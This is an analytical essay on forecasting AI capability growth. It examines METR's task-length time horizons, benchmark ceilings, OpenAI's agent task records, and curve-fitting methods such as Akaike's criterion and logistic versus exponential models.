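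Calling one model "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale of capability, which nobody has, and saying that models are "improving twice as fast as last year" requires at least an interval scale. METR's forecast of month-long tasks is easier to justify than either claim, because it measures tasks in human time and concerns tasks like METR's. It still requires the line to continue beyond the task lengths at which Nguyen and Fithian checked how difficulty for AI relates to human time.

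### Ceilings and noise near the top of a test

Scores on a benchmark with a maximum flatten near the top even if models keep improving at the same rate. In the ECI formula, successive one-unit gains in capability raise the score from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%, and the next adds less than 3 points. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that progress was stalling. Faulty questions lower the highest achievable score further. If 2% of a test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and METR's method would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

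METR's horizon has no maximum value, but METR estimates it from tasks of limited length. Estimating where a model's success rate crosses 50% requires tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. Once a model solves many of the longest tasks, the data put only a weak upper bound on its horizon. That is why METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the one for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours.

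The flat success curve makes this worse, because near its midpoint the curve for Opus 4.5 falls by only about 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. METR's original collection had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model's true success rate on 14 independent tasks is one half, chance alone will typically move the observed rate by 13 points, equivalent to a factor of 2.5 in task length. In January 2026 METR raised the number of long tasks to 31, which reduces the factor to about 1.8. METR's actual estimate uses all the tasks, so these figures only indicate the size of the problem.

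Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* replied to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, which some forecasters said had broken the chart with its horizon of about 16 hours. He pointed out that the chart still has plenty of room if METR requires success in 80% or 95% of attempts. He is right, but METR's tasks at the time could not measure much of that range. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each task-length bracket. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 98% success gives a horizon of 22 seconds, which reflects the limits of a two-parameter curve more than the model's ability.

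### From benchmark tasks to real work

Even a perfectly measured horizon would describe only performance on METR's tasks. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how these differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgements of value. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to economise on a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences.

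Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. One of their examples is a task to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. The experts presumably spent much of that time reading the rules and handling special cases, which need not be what makes a task hard for a machine.

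The objection goes too far when applied to METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a good guide to how difficult those tasks are for AI, apart from the flat stretch. The objection is stronger for other tasks. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly follow the hours of work. METR's author writes that he still doesn't know why.

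METR has also applied its method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. At a doubling every seven months, these tasks lag software by three to four years, if those abilities improve equally fast. Defenders of the trend argue that it is robust because it appears in several fields. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin counters that the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. He says that annotators guessed many of the task times, that the tasks are similarly artificial, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If he is right, the agreement between fields is weaker evidence than it would be if the benchmarks had different flaws.

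METR's evaluations of 20 November 2026 include more work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article plausibly attributes the gap to developers' use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success automatically. Success on METR's main tasks can also be checked automatically, so the training may raise the horizon faster than it raises performance on other work.

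The Remote Labor Index offers another comparison, using 240 real jobs that clients had given to freelancers, together with the product that each client accepted. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard in 99 of these jobs (41.25%). Claude Opus 5.5 met it in 21.25%. Current models can evidently do a good deal of paid work, but these jobs come with a finished brief and all the necessary files.

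### OpenAI's records of its own research tasks

The most direct evidence about work inside an AI company comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published how often its researchers' coding agents finished real tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored model training, but in 25% when they wrote software for running finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences, so it would change if researchers changed the mix of work, even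 if the agents' abilities stayed the same.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, so it would be surprising if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. The success rates would understate progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent.

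Naam compared such records with benchmark-based estimates and found the estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This comparison is open to several objections. The estimates were converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. They also count the hours a generally skilled programmer would need, while specialists may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. A task that takes an OpenAI specialist 16 minutes could therefore take nearly three hours on METR's scale, which would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faulty tools.

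A constant difference between specialists and other programmers can't explain the widening of the gap, which is the more important part of his case. The choice of success rate may matter a great deal here. If we apply METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's four percentages, treating the two brackets as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it extends a curve from two brackets to much shorter tasks, but it suggests how agents could finish far more long tasks than before while becoming barely more reliable on short ones. A forecast of how much research AI can take over without supervision depends more on the slower 80% trend.

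### Perplexity and unknown thresholds

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress. This measure requires no human timings or test questions. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It equals e^L, where L is the model's loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

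Unlike the ECI, loss measures prediction on a scale with a true zero and a fixed unit, and the same text can test both weak and strong models. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a straight line in perplexity is not enough to determine which abilities appear where along it.

Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, such as finding the decisive step of a proof. A model without the skill gives the right token a probability of 1%, and a model with it gives 99%. Acquiring the skill lowers the loss on that token by 4.6, but the average loss by only 0.00046. That drop is too small to notice on a chart, and slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce an equal one.

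A forecaster can match losses to abilities that some model has already shown, then estimate when other models will acquire them. If no model has shown an ability, there is no known loss to match it to. Even if the trend line correctly predicts the loss of a model in 2028, the forecaster can't tell from it whether the ability will first appear with that model, will have appeared two years earlier, or needs a loss that no one will reach for decades.

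## Choosing among curves that fit the same data

Even a series measured without error does not determine how it will continue, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and take different values beyond those points.

Take the five FrontierMath Tier 4 records again, which came 0, 3, 4, 6 and 10 months after July 2025. Exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through all five. Call it q(t), with t in months. Extended to September 2026 (t = 14), it gives 77%. Now add a term that is zero at all five dates:

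score = q(t) + c × t(t − 3)(t − 4)(t − 6)(t − 10).

This curve passes through the same five points whatever the value of c. In September the added term equals 49,280c, so we can get any prediction for that month by choosing c. With c = −0.00155 the prediction is roughly zero, but the curve differs from the original by at most 1.3 points between July 2025 and May 2026.

We can dismiss the second curve because a record, by definition, can't fall back to zero. The five scores themselves don't rule the curve out. If we choose c to give 60% or 90% instead, we need another reason to reject it.

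### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" raises the same difficulty for words. An object is *grue* if it is green and first examined before some future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. We expect emeralds first examined in 2030 to be green if we generalise over "green", but blue if we generalise over "grue", even though the evidence and the form of the argument are the same in both cases.

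Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial only because we start with "green" and "blue", and so need to mention a date to define it. Let *bleen* cover blue things examined before 2030 and green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" the artificial word.

A trend line can have a grue-like rival too. The least-squares line through the Tier 4 records is 2.6 + 4.5t. Suppose a rival is identical up to May 2026 and then rises at half the rate, so that it predicts 56% for September instead of 65%. The two have the same residuals because they differ only after the last record. The rival bends when plotted against t, but we can define a clock u that agrees with t until May 2026 and runs at half speed afterwards. Plotted against u, the rival is the straight line 2.6 +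 4.5u, and the original line bends.

Goodman's own solution was to project the words that people have often projected successfully before, which he called *entrenched*. This favours "green" over "grue" and months over u. It is less useful for the choices forecasters face. Ordinary and logarithmic axes both have long records of successful use, so entrenchment gives no reason to prefer a straight line to an exponential.

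### Fewer parameters and Akaike's criterion

Most people would choose the simplest curve that fits reasonably well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several meanings of simplicity, including fewer entities, fewer adjustable parameters and a more unified explanation. In curve fitting, simplicity usually means fewer adjustable parameters. A line has two, and a quartic (a polynomial of degree four) has five.

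Fewer parameters might give better predictions because a flexible curve bends to follow the errors in the data, which is called *overfitting*. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, imagines a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. We could suppose that it comes at about 12:00, or that it cycles through exactly those three times. The second hypothesis fits the data perfectly, but nobody would use it to plan a journey.

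The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large a correction overfitting calls for. His criterion gives each family of curves the score

log L − d,

and recommends the family with the highest score. L is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data according to the best-fitting curve in the family, so log L rewards a close fit. The number of adjustable parameters is d. Akaike considered how well a fitted curve would do, on average, across all the data sets that the same process could have produced. Fitting the curve to one of them makes log L too high by about d, so he subtracted d. Statisticians often write the criterion as −2 log L + 2d and look for the lowest value, which gives the same ranking.

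The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result into the philosophy of science in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…* (1994). They argued that the data can help us choose what form a curve should take, because Akaike's score estimates how accurately each family of curves will predict. Earlier accounts had held that the data can't guide this choice, and that we must rely on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory.

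To apply the criterion to the Tier 4 records, we assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then log L equals minus the sum of squared residuals divided by 18, plus a constant that can be left out because it is the same for every curve.

| Curve | Parameters (d) | Sum of squared residuals | log L − d | Prediction for September 2026 | Prediction for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
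| Line | 2 | 20.0 | −3.1 | 65% | 79% |
| Quadratic | 3 | 13.7 | −3.8 | 72% | 92% |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | 77% | 150% |

The line ranks first although it fits the data worst. The quartic makes the data about three times as probable as the line does, but it would have to make them more than e³, or about 20, times as probable to justify its three extra parameters.

This ranking depends on the assumed error. If the standard deviation were below 1.8 points, the quartic would rank first. That seems too small, because one problem in a set of 48 is worth 2.1 points and a model can easily get one more or one fewer by luck. Estimating the error from the residuals wouldn't work, because the quartic's residuals are all zero, which would make its likelihood infinite, and no penalty could outweigh that. Akaike's derivation also assumes a large data set, and five data points are far too few for the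 result to be reliable.

The criterion doesn't solve Goodman's riddle either. The rival curve that uses the half-speed clock has two parameters and the same residuals as the line, so it also scores −3.1.

### Simplicity depends on the description

According to Norton, a weakness of any rule that counts parameters is that the count depends on which quantities we choose to plot. He generated points with very little noise from the law y = x, with x between 0 and 0.9. Then he replaced x with z, the angle whose sine is x. The law became y = sin z, which no polynomial matches exactly. He fitted polynomials in z of degree one to four. They matched the data well but gave wrong values as soon as he extended them past the last point.

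People often relabel quantities like this. We can compare cars by speed or by the time they take to cover a fixed distance, and fitting lines to one will generally give different results from fitting lines to the other. Engineers measure loudness in decibels, a logarithm of the sound's power. Whether a plot of a fading signal is straight depends on the physics. If something absorbs the signal, the logarithm of its strength falls in a straight line with distance, but if the signal fades because it spreads out in space, we get a straight line only by taking the logarithm of the distance as well.

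Nineteenth-century astronomers fitting a path to a new comet tried a parabola first, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola, rather than starting with a straight line. They did so because they knew how gravity moves a body around the sun and that most comets have very elongated orbits. Norton concludes that a good appeal to simplicity is shorthand for background facts like these.

He does not reject Akaike's criterion, but he argues that Forster and Sober drew too general a lesson from it, because its penalty follows from specific assumptions about how the data arose. One of them is that the true process belongs to the family under test. When we score the line, we assume that some line is correct and that the scatter around it is error, so we can't use the score to show that the truth is a line, much less that it will remain one.

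Norton's objection matters much more for extrapolation than for interpolation. A line fitted to time horizons and a line fitted to their logarithms soon give very different forecasts, and we can't choose between them by counting parameters, because each has two.

### Predicting more of the same, and predicting something new

Akaike's average covers new data sets that resemble the old one. For Tier 4, such a data set would have five new scores at the same five dates over the same ten months, with fresh errors. A curve that predicts those scores well may still predict September's score poorly.

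*Cross-validation* has a similar limitation. In the leave-one-out form, the forecaster removes each point in turn, fits the curve to the others, and checks its prediction for the missing point. In a series of 20 points, 18 of these checks are interpolations, and the other two test the curve only one step beyond the remaining data. Cross-validation and Akaike's criterion become equivalent as the sample grows, as the psychologists Busemeyer and Wang note in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (2000).

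Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the error in the estimated parameters, but extrapolation can fail even when the data have no measurement error, as one of Norton's examples shows. The share of whole numbers up to x that are prime is close to 1/(log x − a) for some constant a. He fitted this formula by least squares for x between 10 and 100 and got a = 0.41. For all primes, the best value is a = 1. Up to one million, the fitted formula predicts about 74,600 primes and the formula with a = 1 predicts about 78,000. The true number is 78,498, so the value that fit best between 10 and 100 gave the worse extrapolation.

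Busemeyer and Wang propose a different test, the *generalization criterion*, in which the forecaster scores each curve on conditions outside those used to fit it. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Divide the conditions (not just the observations) into a calibration set and a generalization set, chosen so that the rival models make different predictions for the second.
2. Fit every model to the calibration set and check that the data determine its parameters precisely.
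3. Keep the parameters fixed and predict the results in the generalization set.
4. Choose the model whose predictions are closest to the observed results.

Busemeyer and Wang's method has no penalty for extra parameters. A model that is too flexible predicts the second data set badly because it has fitted noise in the first, and a model that is too simple also predicts badly. Busemeyer and Wang wanted a test that still works with unlimited data. As the sample grows, Akaike's penalty per observation shrinks towards zero and the two halves of a cross-validation become nearly identical, so both of those methods tend to select the most complex model.

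We can try this on Tier 4 using only the four records that existed in January 2026. The sum of squared residuals is 18.7 for a line and 0.7 for a quadratic. With the same assumed error of 3 points, their Akaike scores are equal, because the quadratic's better fit exactly offsets the penalty for its extra parameter. For May, however, the line predicts 46% and the quadratic 69%, while the actual record was 48%.

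The generalization criterion clearly favours the line, whereas Akaike's criterion did not settle the choice. But this is a single test, and four points do not determine the parameters as precisely as Busemeyer and Wang require. The test also reached only four months ahead, so passing it justifies some trust in a curve over a few months but gives little support to a forecast for 2030.

New conditions can also differ in more than date. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2008) fitted eight models of human learning to each participant's choices in one gambling task, then used the same parameters to predict that person's choices in a different gambling task. An equally demanding test of an AI trend would check whether it holds in years of flat investment, which METR's data do not include.

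### Patterns in the residuals

We can rule out some curves without new data by checking their residuals. The econometrician Spanos (2007), in *Curve Fitting, the Reliability of Inductive Inference, and the Error-Statistical Approach*, argues that the best curve is one whose residuals have no systematic pattern, which need not be the curve with the smallest residuals. A pattern means the curve has missed a regularity in the data, even if it passes close to every point.

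For example, the five time horizons in the earlier series doubled every seven months, from 1 hour to 16. A straight line fitted to them on an ordinary axis has an R² of 0.87, which looks respectable. Its residuals are +2.0, −0.6, −2.2, −1.8 and +2.6 hours. The values lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, so the true curve bends upward. Seven months after the last point, the line predicts 17 hours, but the true value is 32.

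Five residuals are too few to prove much, but in a longer series the pattern is easy to test. If 20 residuals were in random order, the sign would change at about half of the 19 steps from one residual to the next. A curve that doesn't fit a single bend in the data may leave only two sign changes. If we treat the signs as coin flips, the chance of two or fewer changes is about 1 in 2,700.

Spanos objected to Akaike's criterion in *The Curve-Fitting Problem, Akaike-type Model Selection, and the Error Statistical Approach* (2006) because it has no standard for when a curve has captured the regularities in the data. It only ranks the candidates against each other, so a forecaster who compares just a line and a parabola will get a winner even if both leave obvious patterns in the residuals. It makes sense to check the residuals before comparing scores.

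His later paper illustrates the argument with Kepler's and Ptolemy's models of planetary motion. With enough circles moving on circles, a model like Ptolemy's can closely match a planet's observed positions, so a close match alone is a poor test of the model.

Random-looking residuals are necessary for trusting a forecast, but not sufficient. They may look random because the curve is right, or because the data stop before the rival curves diverge.

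### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

A *logistic curve* is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is

y = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − m))).

Here L is the ceiling (no longer a likelihood), k is the initial growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the time at which y reaches L/2. Well before the midpoint, t − m is a large negative number, so the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1 and we can ignore the 1. That leaves

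y ≈ L × exp(k(t − m)) = (L × exp(−km)) × exp(kt).

This is an ordinary exponential. The data determine its growth rate k and its starting level, L × exp(−km), but not L and m separately. Raising the ceiling L by a factor of 1,000 and moving the midpoint m about ten doubling times later leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged. With a doubling time of seven months, ten doublings take nearly six years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every measurement so far while one expects growth to level off nearly six years later than the other does, at a ceiling 1,000 times higher.

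We can calculate exactly when the two kinds of curve separate. Dividing the exponential by the logistic curve gives 1 + exp(k(t − m)), which equals 1/(1 − y/L). How far the exponential overshoots thus depends only on how close the logistic curve is to its ceiling:

| Share of the ceiling reached | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential too high by | 1% | 11% | 33% | 100% | 900% |

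At a tenth of the logistic curve's ceiling, the exponential is only 11% too high, and few measurements of AI capability are that accurate. At the midpoint, it is too high by a factor of two. Growing from a tenth of the ceiling to the midpoint takes 3.2 of the initial doubling times, or about 22 months if the quantity initially doubles every seven months. If measurements are typically off by a third, no single measurement will stand out from the exponential until the logistic curve reaches a quarter of its ceiling, 11 months before the midpoint.

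A forecaster can do better than this by averaging over many measurements. But refitting the exponential as new data arrive again makes part of the slowdown harder to see, because the fitted growth rate falls a little each time. The logistic curve's true growth rate is k(1 − y/L), so it has dropped by only 10% when y reaches a tenth of the ceiling L. The interval around METR's original doubling time was too wide to rule out a change of that size.

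Epidemic forecasting has the same problem, even with more data. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Mario Castro and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model that included lockdowns to the spread of COVID-19 in Spain. New infections were already slowing, but the model still could not predict when they would peak or whether the measures would be enough to stop the spread. Its predictions were reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths diverged very quickly. This happened even with simulated data that contained no errors, so better case counts would not have solved the problem.

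A Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, but its growth rate falls from the start, so a forecaster might notice the slowdown long before the midpoint. Seeing no slowdown is therefore evidence against a Gompertz curve with a low ceiling, but hardly any evidence against a logistic curve whose midpoint is still far off.

Sometimes the forecaster also knows the ceiling in advance. A test score can't exceed 100%, so for Tier 4 we can set L = 100 and estimate only k and m. The fitted logistic curve predicts 73% for September 2026 and 85% for December, and it never gives an impossible score. Its Akaike score is −3.7, slightly worse than the straight line's −3.1. The logistic curve is still the better choice for a long forecast, because the 100% limit comes from how the test is marked and doesn't have to be inferred from the five scores. A time horizon has no such maximum, so a forecaster who expects it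 to level off needs other evidence for a ceiling.

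## Exponential or levelling off: the dispute over METR's time horizons

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that its midpoint had passed eight months earlier. METR had fitted an exponential to the horizons of many of the same models. METR's curve reaches a month-long horizon around 2029, while the logistic curve never exceeds about four hours.

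### METR's case for an exponential

In the revised version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) regress the logarithm of the horizon on release date and find that the horizon doubles every 207 days. An appendix reports an R² of at least 0.96, depending on the exact data and method. The fit is close, but it spans nearly 12 doublings, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. If the models were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.96 would still leave typical misses of a factor of 1.6, which is enough to hide the start of a slowdown.

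METR compared the exponential with a straight line on an ordinary axis and with a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Both fit badly. The appendix also considers three more flexible alternatives and gives reasons for not relying on them:

- In a *double exponential*, the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially. The ordinary exponential is nearly a special case of this curve, so the double exponential will always fit at least about as well.
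- For a *logistic curve*, the researchers consider it "essentially impossible" to predict when a plateau will come, or whether one will, as long as the data show no sign of levelling off.
- Random-growth models of the kind that economists have fitted to world output give very wide ranges. METR accepts that wide ranges may be appropriate for a long forecast, but left that work to others.

The researchers expected any curve with more than two parameters to overfit because the data included only 11 leading models. They also looked for a plateau on messier tasks, which have features such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on these tasks but improved at a similar rate. The newest model, o3, was above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), so if growth was changing at all, it seemed to be speeding up.

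In the notes to its chart, METR calls the logistic curve "a poor fit" because growth has not slowed. This is badly put, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits the data almost as well as an exponential. METR then makes a better argument, that small differences in such early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

### A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. They fitted

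horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂),

where σ is the logistic function used earlier and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the *inflection point*, the midpoint at which growth in minutes stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. They presented this as a correction to METR, which they said had estimated an inflection far in the future. METR's appendix is more cautious than that, because it says that the data can't date a plateau at all.

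Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but their published figures imply an upper limit on it. They report a mean squared error of 27.37 squared minutes across the 15 models, so the squared errors add up to about 411, and no model can be more than 20.3 minutes from the curve. GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes, came out two months after the midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve was at most 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out and was already above half its ceiling, so the ceiling is below 315 minutes, or five and a quarter hours.

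We can also reconstruct the curve approximately. A logistic curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2025 that passes through the time horizons of GPT-5 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29 minutes) has a ceiling of about 3.7 hours. It also passes within seven minutes of the time horizons of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the original curve is probably similar.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

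Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error:

| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 |
| Two-part model, logistic | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two-part model, flexible spline | 511.80 |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,874.67 |

The single logistic curve's squared error is a twelfth of the exponential's, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 minutes and 18 minutes respectively. The researchers note that they scored every curve on the same models they had used to fit it. They also note that METR's exponential minimises squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the single logistic curve minimises squared error in the horizon itself, which is also the measure they used to score the curves. They accept that the comparison is therefore not fair.

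The second caveat matters a great deal. Suppose that a curve is 20% too high for every model:

| Model | Horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.00004 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 139 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 751 | 0.07 |

When a fit minimises squared errors in minutes, GPT-5 accounts for 84% of the total weight, and the same relative error counts 17 million times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-2. With errors in logarithms, all four models count equally. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and it can be very wrong about the early ones while adding little to the total error. Early on, the reconstructed logistic curve doubles in under three months. Extended back to February 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a ten-thousandth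 of a second, which is too low by a factor of nearly 30,000. This error of almost 15 doublings adds only 0.001 to the sum of squared errors in minutes.

Squared error in minutes is appropriate when measurements are off by about the same number of minutes for every model, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than 18 hours wide, while the uncertainty about GPT-2's horizon is a matter of seconds. The errors are much more similar as ratios, so squared error in the logarithm of the horizon is the better choice. A typical miss of 5 minutes is also suspiciously small for horizons that METR can't measure nearly that precisely.

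There is some reason to give GPT-2 little weight, because a model from 2019 may be a poor guide to those of 2027. But a forecaster can do this openly, by fitting a trend to the logarithms of only the recent horizons. When METR did so for the models of 2024, it found faster growth than over the whole period and no levelling off.

The exponential two-part model includes METR's exponential as a special case, yet its error in the table is eight times as large. This is possible only because Ge and colleagues fitted it to different data, the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. Since the ranking depends so much on how the curves were fitted, it is poor evidence about which shape is right.

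### Base models, reasoning and products of logistic curves

The two-part model is the more interesting half of the paper because it offers a reason for a slowdown. Ge and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to *reasoning*, meaning that developers train a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first such model in their data. They write

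horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where the reasoning term is zero for models without this training. In the main version, base and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time. The fit puts the midpoint for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base models were already slowing down when reasoning arrived and kept the overall trend going for a while.

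They support the idea with a theorem about an idealised case. Take k logistic curves with the same steepness and evenly spaced midpoints, and multiply them. The product goes through three phases:

1. Before the first midpoint, it grows exponentially, at k times the rate of a single curve.
2. Between the first and last midpoints, it keeps growing, but more slowly as each curve levels off.
3. After the last midpoint, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

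This happens because growth rates add when quantities multiply. Each logistic curve contributes a growth rate of 1 early on and almost nothing once it is well past its midpoint. With five widely spaced curves, the total rate falls from 5 to 4 after the first midpoint, then to 3, and eventually to zero. A forecaster who sees only the first phase will find that an exponential fits the data very well, with no sign of the ceiling.

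The theorem is correct, but it fits METR's data less well than the paper suggests. Logistic curves and their products always bend downward on a logarithmic axis, so growth in the idealised case can only slow down, whereas METR's horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. Growth can speed up in the full two-part model because its formula includes a "1 +" term, which the theorem omits. That term lets reasoning start from nothing and then multiply the horizon.

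The estimated midpoint date for reasoning is also weak. It falls more than six months after the last model in the data, and all the reasoning models in the set came out within 14 months. The fit has to infer the midpoint from the early part of the curve, which barely constrains it, as the logistic formula showed.

Ge and colleagues say that a plateau without significant breakthroughs is "baked into" their model. They leave it to people with knowledge of the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. This is fair, but it makes the model hard to test. If growth continues, a defender can always say that a third component has arrived. To rule this out, someone would have to say beforehand what counts as a new component.

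Their claims also vary in strength. The preprint calls continued exponential growth plausible and says its authors do not aim to give a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract says the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods and calls for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts. The error table does not support the stronger title.

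### Four growth shapes with one past

Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), avoids the choice between minutes and logarithms by fitting the results on individual tasks. His model gives each task a difficulty and each AI model an ability, and it lets ability change over time in one of four ways, including linear, quadratic and power-law growth. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so linear growth in ability means an exponential horizon, and quadratic growth means a horizon that grows faster than exponentially. Power-law growth can make the horizon grow faster or slower than exponentially, but the data favoured faster growth.

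| Growth of ability | Parameters | Horizon reaches one month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | – |

Moss scored the shapes by a form of leave-one-out cross-validation, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. The three shapes that keep growing give dates for a one-month horizon that span only ten months, and their intervals overlap. But the linear shape reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming, in July 2032, while the quadratic reaches it in December 2029. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed his starting assumption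 about that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

The saturating curve deserves more attention than the post gives it. It assumes a ceiling on ability, is fitted so that the last few models do not dominate, and matches past data about as well as the other curves. Moss's result is therefore better evidence than Ge and colleagues' own error table for the cautious version of their claim, that the data do not rule out a plateau.

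A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Moss had started with later models. The researcher expected the curved shapes to fit the earlier trend badly, and guessed that the linear shape and a power law that grows slightly faster would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and their scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. He found a kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, which no single smooth curve follows well. He preferred to leave out the older models, since they seem to belong to a different period of growth.

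Both have a point. More years of data would normally help to distinguish exponential growth from levelling off, but only if one curve describes the whole period. If growth changed in 2024, earlier models are little help in estimating the current curve, and the data since then cover too short a time to show how it bends.

### What the next models showed

The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the reconstructed ceiling of 3.7 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with a horizon of at least 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. In December 2025, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, above the ceiling at nearly five hours, but that estimate was very uncertain.

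The comparison is inexact because METR measured the new models on its larger set of tasks, which it reports shifted the older models' horizons somewhat. METR (2026) also found an error in its own fits: a penalty term had made the success curves slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Neither effect is large enough to turn a horizon below 4 hours into one of 16 hours.

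These results refute the single logistic curve and its ceiling, but they don't rule out every ceiling. A logistic curve that levels off at 160 hours, just short of METR's one-month mark, has reached only a tenth of its ceiling at 16 hours. At that point, METR's measurements aren't yet enough to distinguish it from an exponential, even though the exponential passes one month within a few years and the logistic curve never does.

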